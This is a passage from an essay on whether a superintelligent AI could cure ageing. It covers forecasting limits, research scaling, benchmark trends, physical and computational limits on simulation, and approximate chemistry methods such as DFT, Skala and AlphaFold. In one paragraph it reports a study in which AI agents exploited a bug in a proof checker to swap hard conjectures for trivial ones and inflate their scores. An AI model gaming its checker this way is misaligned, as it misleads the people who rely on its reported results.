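The first term is the forecaster's own error, which enough skill would reduce to zero. The second is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same *X*. Reducing it takes information beyond *X*, however skilled the forecaster is. A doctor who knows only a patient's age cannot predict a heart attack well, and neither could a superintelligence that knew only the age. A scan and a blood test would probably lower the minimum error for both. Showing that people are near the limit at a task would require estimating both terms for the information a future system could gather, rather than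 for what people use now.

Sotala and AI Impacts provide the main replies to this part of the argument. Sotala notes that prediction can have limits without people being close to them. AI Impacts adds that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence can help even where chaos plays a part. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about particular tasks, but each case needs its own evidence, which the general argument doesn't supply.

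Their point about tools is stronger, but it depends on how much the people contribute. For some years after computers surpassed the best human players, a person working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. Today a person who overrules one of the best programs will usually make the move worse. If "people with tools" includes people who simply pass on a program's answers, then by definition no AI system could surpass human ability, and the comparison would not help us predict how many diseases a system could cure.

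Genewein and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined superintelligence. They considered calling a system superintelligent once it performed about as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They chose instead to compare it with experts limited to 2010 technology, partly to keep the standard fixed.

### Companies, states and research fields

Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone. Genewein and colleagues cite Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, who argues that bureaucracies and markets are already a kind of artificial intelligence. If he is right, researchers could use them to study superhuman ability before a superhuman machine exists.

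An institution's failure to do something does not show that a superintelligence would fail too, because organisations often fail for reasons that have little to do with the problem. Drug companies have not cured Alzheimer's disease despite having many thousands of specialists, laboratories and billions of dollars, but they also have to make a profit, so they do not pursue every treatment that might work. Size makes coordination harder as well. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Large organisations cope by adding layers of management, and information gets lost between the layers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker directly. AI workers might also think faster than people, and an organisation could copy its best one with everything it had learned,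 whereas a human expert takes decades to train and eventually retires.

An institution's failure is evidence about a superintelligence only if the cause would affect both. Slow committees are mostly a human problem. But if a research program failed because nobody has measured the relevant process in the brain, or because each trial must follow patients for years, a more intelligent system would face the same obstacle until someone took the measurements or completed the trials.

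The achievements of institutions can support the opposite inference. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme to put astronauts on the moon, which none of them could have done alone. If organising ordinary people can achieve this, organising millions of fast AI workers might achieve far more. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would not amount to a superintelligence.

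That is plausible for work that divides into many separate parts, but copies have a weakness that human teams share only in part. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate some quantity, each estimate has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the estimates of a million advisers reduces the typical error by a factor of 1,000 if their errors are independent, but by only about 29% if the correlation between errors is 0.5. In the second case, further advisers add almost nothing. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together.

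A large group does not always outperform a more able individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against about 50,000 people, who discussed and voted on each move. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but Kasparov won. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

Apollo also had factories, launch sites and a large share of the federal budget. A million AI workers in a data centre would have none of these unless somebody provided them. An institution's success is evidence of what people can achieve by thinking when they also have money, equipment and legal authority. A forecaster who attributes all of that success to thinking will overestimate what a machine without those resources could do.

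### Eighteen times the researchers

Some of the best measurements of what extra thinkers achieve come from research fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A sceptic could conclude that even a huge increase in research effort might not speed up progress, because the easiest discoveries come first.

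Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. It takes years to train a person, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies after about 15 months.

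Bloom and colleagues' figures support this reply. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period they studied, so each doubling required only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling of computing power also doubled the number of artificial researchers, their number would grow much faster than the number needed.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the 18-fold increase includes equipment as well as people. Copying a program 18 times would not reproduce that increase, because it would not build 18 times as many chip laboratories. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

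The other reason is that more researchers do not produce progress in proportion to their number. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard economic model of this:

rate of progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. If λ were 0.5, then 18 times as many researchers would make progress only about 4.2 times faster.

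Ord also warns against confusing more labour with more intelligence. Many recent models of AI that improves itself assume a system that does research as well as a person, and calculate how many copies could run as the software became more efficient. He calls the result a "labour explosion". It may well be a lower bound on what would happen, since the copies could also work on making themselves smarter. But these models leave out discoveries that depend on greater intelligence rather than more workers, so they can't be used to predict such discoveries.

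### What the test scores show

Current AI systems are the only basis for extrapolation that produces new data every month, and they have improved more than many sceptics expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When Tier 4 was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems.

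The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a set of 43 that Epoch AI (June 2026) published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change in problems explains very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 had been unusable, a system that solved two or three of the rest would have scored no more than about 10%.

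METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. By May 2026, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

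Extending the trend from 16-hour tasks to ten years of one expert's work, or about 20,000 hours, would require a little over ten doublings. That would take two and a half years at 89 days per doubling, or five and a half years at 196 days. Both estimates assume a constant doubling time, and they would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software work that a computer can score.

Small errors grow quickly when one extends a curve like this. Ord describes a common model in which capability *A* grows at a rate of *kA*^*r*. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if *r* is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite time. The table shows three versions with the same starting level and initial growth rate (*A* = 1 and *k* = 1, with time in years).

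| Years | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

After one year, the three curves differ by less than the likely error in any measure of capability. After ten years, one of them has reached about a thousand and another has no finite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and takes the infinite value to mean that the model must break down earlier. We cannot tell from the first year's data when that would happen. A process that will level off at some ceiling grows almost exactly like an exponential while it is far below that ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% lower than the exponential's.

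### Why the trends give no date for curing ageing

Statisticians can combine many tests into one scale, a method that Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching and consider sound. In a typical version, a model's expected score on a test is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as ability approaches difficulty. This comes closer than IQ to the common scale that forecasters need. To use it for ageing, however, one would have to know *D* for ageing, and statisticians estimate *D* from the scores of models that have taken the test. Every system so far has scored zero at curing ageing. That gives a minimum for the difficulty but no maximum, so the calculation cannot produce a date.

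The tests also consist of problems with known answers. Somebody had solved each FrontierMath problem before an AI system saw it, so a solution was certain to exist. Nobody knows whether ageing has a cure in the usual sense, or whether it is one problem or hundreds. AI systems have also begun to produce new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof by an OpenAI system about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of further manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check line by line. These results weaken the objection that AI can only repeat what people already know. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, and it can't do that for a treatment for ageing.

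How quickly results can be checked matters for the same reason that feedback matters to human experts. A system learning mathematics can attempt thousands of problems a day and find out immediately which attempts succeeded. Mice live for two or three years and people for about eighty, so directly testing a treatment meant to slow ageing takes years in mice and decades in people, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Genewein and colleagues expect evaluation to be slow and progress to be noisy wherever the goal is as open-ended as scientific discovery.

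Fast automatic scoring can also mislead, because systems may exploit bugs in the scorer. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others began using the trick on problems they had failed to solve, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. The recorded scores would have suggested great mathematical ability. A person can look for this kind of cheating in a proof by reading what the system wrote, but finding out for sure whether a drug that improves a blood test also lengthens life means waiting to see how long patients live.

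## Could a superintelligent system simulate reality exactly?

If a system could simulate a patient exactly, it could test a treatment for ageing without waiting for anyone to grow old. People have given several reasons why no computer could exactly simulate anything as complicated as a person, let alone the whole world. Some are theorems, though these often rule out less than they seem to. Others are estimates of the computing resources needed, which depend heavily on how the programmer sets up the calculation.

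### Storing the state of 28 electrons

In classical physics, six numbers describe a particle, three for its position and three for its velocity. Describing twice as many particles takes only twice as many numbers. Quantum mechanics requires far more numbers because the electrons in a material share a single joint state, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

Suppose a programmer divides space into a grid with *K* points along each of its three dimensions. One electron could be at any of *K*³ points, so *N* electrons have *K*^(3*N*) possible arrangements, and the state takes about that many numbers. The basic unit of table salt is one sodium atom, with 11 electrons, and one chlorine atom, with 17. Even on a very coarse grid with *K* = 10, the state of these 28 electrons takes

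10^(3 × 28) = 10⁸⁴ numbers

Even a coarse grid with 20 points per dimension would take about 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

These figures are for a brute-force description on an ordinary computer, and more efficient methods exist. Electrons are identical, and exchanging two of them changes only the sign of the number, so the programmer can store the number for one arrangement and work out the rest. If we ignore a property called spin, this reduces 10⁸⁴ to about 2 × 10⁵⁴, still more than the number of atoms in 10,000 Earths. A quantum computer would need far less memory, because its memory units, called qubits, can also have a joint state. About 280 qubits could hold the state of all 28 electrons. But measuring them would give only 280 ones and zeros, so nobody could read out the whole state.

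Many questions don't require the whole state. A chemist may want only the energy that holds the crystal together. This is a single number, and approximate methods can often estimate it from the overall density of the electrons. The full list of numbers describing *N* electrons grows exponentially with *N*, but nobody has proved that every useful question about real materials needs such a list, so a superintelligence might find shortcuts that we don't know.

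### How much a computer can do

The laws of physics also limit computers themselves. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The information cannot vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a supercomputer using 20 megawatts could erase at most about 7 × 10²⁷ bits a second. But Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, so Landauer's minimum does not limit computing as such.

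Energy sets a firmer limit on speed. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, notes that critics found errors in Bremermann's reasoning, and relies instead on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore perform at most

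2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second

Lloyd applied this formula to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If it could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. Jacob Bekenstein derived a more general limit on memory from the physics of black holes. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's laptop could store.

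Nobody knows how to build anything like the ultimate laptop, which would have to run at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even that machine would help little with problems whose number of steps grows exponentially. In a year, one of today's fastest supercomputers could finish a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* up to 84. The ultimate laptop, which would be about 5 × 10³² times as fast, could do so only for *n* up to 193.

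In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd made the same kind of estimate for the observable universe. Its matter could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. The memory might rise to 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity to check this with. The salt calculation's 10⁸⁴ numbers would fit into 10⁹⁰ bits, but two more electrons would bring the list to 10⁹⁰ numbers, which would not fit because each number takes several bits.

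Lloyd points out that his figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. A computer built from part of the universe would have less, so it could not simulate the whole in full detail. The figures are rough, but this conclusion does not depend on their exact values. It leaves open whether a large computer could simulate something much smaller, such as a cell.

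### Measuring the starting point

To simulate a particular real patient, a system would first have to find out the patient's exact state. This would be hard even in classical physics. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording six 64-bit numbers for each would take about 10²⁵ bits, roughly 10,000 times Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for the memory of all the world's computers in 2001. The record would still contain rounding errors, which would eventually ruin the forecast if what was being simulated were chaotic.

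In quantum physics, better instruments cannot solve the problem. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle states that the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least *ħ*/2. If an electron's position is certain to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by nearly 600 kilometres a second. Laplace's demon needed exact values for both position and momentum, but in standard quantum mechanics an electron does not have exact values for both at the same time.

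A modern demon would need the quantum state instead. But according to the no-cloning theorem, nothing can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Even a demon that somehow knew the state could, for many events, calculate only probabilities, at least on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics. It could calculate the chance that a radioactive atom would decay in the next hour, but not whether the atom would decay.

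These limits are as secure as quantum mechanics, which has passed every test so far. They rule out a perfect copy of a particular piece of the world, but they do not prevent a computer from simulating an invented world that follows the same laws. They also make almost no difference to some predictions about real objects, such as when a comet will return, which can be calculated without knowing the comet's quantum state.

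### A simulator inside its own world

The physicist David Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that no computer can correctly predict every aspect of every physical system's future before it happens, even if physics is classical and the computer has unlimited memory and perfect measurements. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he extended the argument and concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", even about a classical universe without chaos.

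The core of the proof is to ask the computer, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. More intelligence or memory cannot help. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert showed that the limit holds even in a universe with a finite number of possible states and for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer.

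This theorem proves that no computer can be infallible, but it requires only one question that the computer must get wrong, however many others it gets right. Wolpert also notes that a second device might be able to answer the question that the first gets wrong. Similarly, a person determined to do the opposite of whatever a computer announces will always prove the announcement wrong. But if the computer seals its prediction in an envelope, the person can't react to it, and nothing in the theorem prevents the prediction from being right.

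### Questions that no program can always answer

Some limits apply to every computer program, whatever world it runs in. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Determining this is called the halting problem, and mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. A program can still solve many individual cases of the halting problem.

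Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no program can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles in a material and always determine whether the material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest, and it determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures.

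"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes imaginary materials that contain a computation. The particles lie on a square grid, and their lowest-energy state includes a record of every step of a computer program. The forces between the particles encode the program's input. A pattern of tiles that never repeats provides room for runs of every length, and the design adds energy whenever a run stops, so the material has a gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. Anyone who could always tell whether such a material has a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

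A superintelligent system that ran on a computer could not do this either. But the theorem concerns an infinite grid. Given enough time and memory, a program could calculate the energies of any finite piece of material. Cubitt and colleagues identify a more practical difficulty. One of their materials can appear to have no gap in larger and larger simulations until a gap suddenly opens, and no program can calculate in general the size at which this happens. For such materials, extrapolating from simulations of small samples would give the wrong answer without warning.

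Nobody has found such a material in nature. The 2015 paper describes its models as highly artificial and leaves open whether the result would still hold if they were changed slightly. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, answered part of this question for a later version of the proof, in which the particles form a chain. That version divides the chain into segments. Forming a segment lowers the energy, but by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer. They added a fixed energy penalty to each boundary between segments. Even a tiny penalty outweighs the reduction once the segments are long enough, so programs that need longer segments to stop no longer affect the gap. The problem then becomes decidable, because a computer has to check only chains up to a certain length.

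Real materials always contain small imperfections, so the result makes it less likely that undecidability matters for real chains of particles. But it covers only one kind of change, and it is unclear whether anything similar works for the square grid. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia note that the grid's tile pattern is very rigid, and that researchers do not expect such a simple change to disrupt it.

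### Does undecidability make the universe impossible to simulate?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no computer of any kind could simulate our universe, and that the idea that we live in a simulation is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Faizal and colleagues treat a hypothetical final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms and rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory of this kind, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They take these statements to include physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes. They conclude that the universe must also contain a "non-algorithmic" layer that makes such facts true. Since a simulation follows an algorithm, it would leave this layer out.

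*Provability vs. Execution*, a short reply by the independent author Evan Redden (2025), argues that limits on what people can prove do not limit what a computer can carry out. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Yet any laptop can apply the rules to produce the next step, because it does not need to know how the pattern will end.

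Redden's objection is correct. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, one would have to show that its evolution from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. The spectral gap is not an example, since it is undecidable for infinite systems and a real crystal is finite. Gödel's theorem doesn't establish that the unprovable statements describe black holes, and Faizal and colleagues assert this without deriving it. They also define the extra layer as something no algorithm can reproduce, so their conclusion about simulation assumes what they needed to prove.

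But the reply does not show that a simulation is possible. Redden appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, in effect the claim that no physical process can compute what an ordinary computer can't. Most physicists and computer scientists find this plausible, but nobody has proved it. If the laws of physics involved quantities that no program can calculate, an exact simulation would be impossible.

### Simulating human history by leaving most of it out

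One argument that Faizal and colleagues reject comes from Bostrom's "Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003). Bostrom suggested that an advanced civilisation could run simulations of its ancestors, and he estimated the computation required from the number of people who have ever lived. He assumed 100 billion people living 50 years each, about 30 million seconds in a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain, the same uncertain range as in 1998. He put the total at roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Multiplying his assumptions gives about ten times as much, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

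Lloyd's ultimate laptop could perform Bostrom's figure of 10³⁶ operations in a tiny fraction of a second. Simulating the universe in full would take at least 10¹²⁰ operations, which is 10⁸⁴ times as many. Bostrom's figure is lower because his simulation leaves out almost everything except people's minds. The inside of the Earth and the distant stars would need very little detail, and the computer could simulate microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope.

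His estimate is therefore no evidence that exact simulation is computationally feasible. The simulation would not have to match our own past, because the simulated people could live different lives. Predicting what a real person would do next would require a much closer match to reality.

### Simulating one person's decision

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that philosophers have debated since 1969, involves a prediction like this. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) considers how accurate the predictor could be.

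The predictor could do better than chance using ordinary statistics, such as knowing that most philosophy students take both boxes. Neal argues that to be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, it would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail. It would scan the brain, run the simulation faster than real time, and fill the boxes before the person began to think. It would also have to simulate the room, because the choice could depend on whether a pencil lead broke during a calculation or an old memory came to mind.

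Neal concludes that a perfect simulation would be possible in principle in a classical world, but that the no-cloning theorem rules it out in ours. It is unknown whether the theorem matters for decisions. If thinking depends only on fairly coarse features of the brain, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, a predictor might be able to measure them well enough without harming the person. Neal guesses, without much confidence, that one could create a conscious simulation very similar to the person, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently. Genewein and colleagues include uploading human brains among the things that even a superintelligence might not be able to do.

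Some attempts to be unpredictable would fail against a good simulation. A person might choose by adding up the digits of their phone number and seeing whether the total was even, but the simulated person would add up the same digits. Basing the choice on the clicks of a Geiger counter would work much better, because radioactive decay is random.

An AI system that runs on a digital computer is much easier to predict than a person. Engineers design digital computers so that their contents can be copied exactly, and the quantum behaviour of the chips doesn't interfere. As Neal points out, a predictor could run a copy of the AI on a faster computer and learn its choice before the original makes it. This does not conflict with Wolpert's theorem, because the faster computer is predicting another machine, not itself. But the copy would have to receive exactly the same input as the original. If the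 original were watching the outside world through a camera, the predictor would have to predict what the camera would record.

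## When is an approximate simulation good enough?

Whether an approximate simulation is good enough depends on how much error the task allows and how hard it is to get the error below that level. For example, nobody can make an exact copy of a patient, but a doctor doesn't need one to choose a dose. There is no general theorem for deciding when an approximation is good enough, so the best evidence comes from fields where scientists have already tried using them.

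### What a hardness proof rules out

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that, if they are right, not even a superintelligence can run a deterministic algorithm that quickly finds the best route for every possible list.

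Almost nobody needs an algorithm that finds the exact shortest route for every list of cities. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists ways to do without one. A programmer can use a method that works on typical lists but not on the worst ones, accept a small chance of error, or settle for a route slightly longer than the shortest. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. A programmer can also change the problem, for example by having a warehouse robot that sees badly follow white lines on the floor.

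Some problems are hard even to approximate. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to make a set of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of conditions. Each condition gives a required answer for three of the choices, and is met if at least one of the three matches. Choosing at random meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a higher fraction, even on lists where all the conditions can be met. But this too is a worst-case result, and engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with millions of conditions.

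In the LessWrong thread *Complexity no bar to AI*, one reader defends complexity theory as "a decent heuristic", especially when it concerns approximate answers to average cases. Keith Adams (2026) goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, arguing that hardness is a sturdier basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do, because only hardness has a technical definition. He is right about the definition, but nobody has proved most of the theorems he would need about approximate answers to typical cases.

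Nobody knows the shortest route through all 1.9 million cities, but a separate calculation gives a lower limit on its length, so programmers can tell how close their routes are to the shortest. Most simulations have no such guarantee, so people have to try them to find out how good they are, as with the shortcuts in chess programs.

### What it costs to calculate a band gap

Gwern was answering the technology writer Ramez Naam, whose main example of a hard problem was chemistry. Physicists and chemists have spent decades learning what approximations can achieve there. A good example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb.

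Suppose you want to compute the band gap of a crystal that nobody has made, to within 1%, from its structure. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons, but storing the exact solution would take an impossible amount of memory. Most use density functional theory (DFT) instead, which works with the overall density of the electrons. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in DFT, the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for the quantum interactions among the electrons.

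The simplest guess, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. Its running time grows as *N*³, where *N* is the number of electrons. GW, a more accurate method, takes better account of how electrons affect each other, but its running time grows as *N*⁴. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and each step takes as long in GW as in LDA, the running times are as follows.

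| Electrons | LDA (*N*³) | GW (*N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The computation required doesn't grow exponentially in either case, yet the last calculation would take 19,000 years, longer than recorded history. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Ten years of growth at both rates would multiply the available computing power by about 550,000, reducing the 19,000 years to about 13 days if the work divided perfectly among the machines.

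A faster computer would produce the same errors, because they come from the approximations. LDA often gets the band gaps of simple crystals wrong by a factor of two or more, and a quick version of GW still misses by 20% or more for some materials. In a comparison that Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published in 2006, a fuller version of GW was very accurate for some crystals but wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. These figures are also all for perfect crystals. The band gap of a real piece of silicon depends on its temperature and impurities, which somebody has to measure.

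Such calculations are still very useful for choosing what to test. Suppose one material in 1,000 has the property an engineer wants, and a simulation passes 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. The laboratory then has to test about 56 materials for each good one it finds, instead of 1,000. It can't skip the tests, because most of the materials that pass the simulation are still bad.

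### Learning the unknown term

In 2023, many physicists who did these calculations expected little from machine learning. Most learned models at the time either gave DFT a better starting guess or imitated its results, and those that imitated it also reproduced its errors. A more promising idea was to learn the unknown exchange–correlation functional itself. Google DeepMind had done this in 2021 with a functional called DM21, but it took a lot of computation to run.

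Microsoft's functional, Skala, takes less computation and is more accurate. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Skala, a small neural network, on about 400,000 energy differences. Most of these came from slow, highly accurate calculations that do not rely on DFT. On 55 sets of test problems about molecules made of common elements, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The error was 5.6 for the best conventional functional with the same *N*³ scaling and 3.2 for the best one with *N*⁴ scaling.

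For these molecules, a learned model can be more accurate than ordinary DFT if its training data are more accurate, without the extra computing time that chemists had come to expect. Skala's error also kept falling as its training data became more varied, which suggests that further improvement is possible.

Chemists generally want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. In another test, Skala's average error was 0.92 on 183 of the 200 small molecules and 1.23 on all 200, which implies an error of about 4.6 on the remaining 17. The electrons in those 17 molecules are harder to describe, and Luise and colleagues had no training data for such cases. Small errors in energy can matter a lot because reaction rates depend on energy exponentially. In a set of 76 energy barriers to reactions, Skala's average error was 1.75, enough to make a predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 20 at room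 temperature.

Skala's training data contained no crystals, so band gaps were a harder test. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on solids without retraining it. Its average error for the band gaps of 15 materials was 0.43 electronvolts, much better than common functionals that need similar amounts of computing and comparable to widely used ones that need more. But silicon's band gap is only about 1.1 electronvolts, so an error of that size would be nearly 40%. Skala also placed the atoms in crystals too close together. The target of 1% for any material is still far away, and nobody has shown whether it can be reached with a reasonable amount of computing.

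### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis made a much broader conjecture in his Nobel lecture in December 2024, that a classical learning algorithm (one that runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one) can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural things have survived a kind of selection, such as evolution for proteins, weathering for mountains and gravity for orbits. He argues that whatever lasts therefore has a structure that a model can learn without searching through every possibility.

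Some theory supports him. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang, John Preskill and colleagues proved that a classical algorithm can learn from measurements of some quantum materials to predict the properties of others in the same phase, as long as the materials have a spectral gap. Under standard assumptions, no classical algorithm could give the same guarantee without the measurements. Measurements can therefore replace a calculation that would otherwise be too hard.

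If "nature" includes everything physics allows, the conjecture is probably false. An encrypted message has a pattern, because anyone with the key can read it. But modern encryption relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn that pattern without the key. Hassabis accepts that factoring large numbers may be an exception.

A narrower version of the conjecture would cover only what evolution and other natural processes have produced. A counterexample would then be a natural material or organism whose regular behavior no classical algorithm can learn efficiently. Materials with strongly interacting electrons, such as high-temperature superconductors, are plausible candidates. But the conjecture does not specify how much data or computing an efficient algorithm may use. Unless someone sets those limits before a test, a defender can blame any failure on too little data or computing.

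### What AlphaFold predicts

Hassabis's best evidence is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A typical chain has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, by one well-known estimate, and finding the one with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second, presumably because evolution has kept the chains that fold easily.

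AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating the folding. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over about fifty years, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the comparison shows which parts of the chain lie close together. Many people had cited predicting protein structure as an intractable problem, but in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the chain was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom.

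AlphaFold usually outputs a single still structure, which does not show how the protein folds or moves. For proteins that switch between two shapes, it often gives only one. It was not designed to predict what a single mutation would do. Parts of many human proteins have no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to predict for them.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether such models had learned the physics. They took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's fuel, and changed the amino acids that hold the ATP in place. The models often put the ATP in the same pocket anyway, although little remained to hold it. Their predictions seem to have relied partly on memorized patterns of where ATP usually binds. Relying on such patterns works well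 for proteins like those in the training data but is risky for a new protein or a new drug.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

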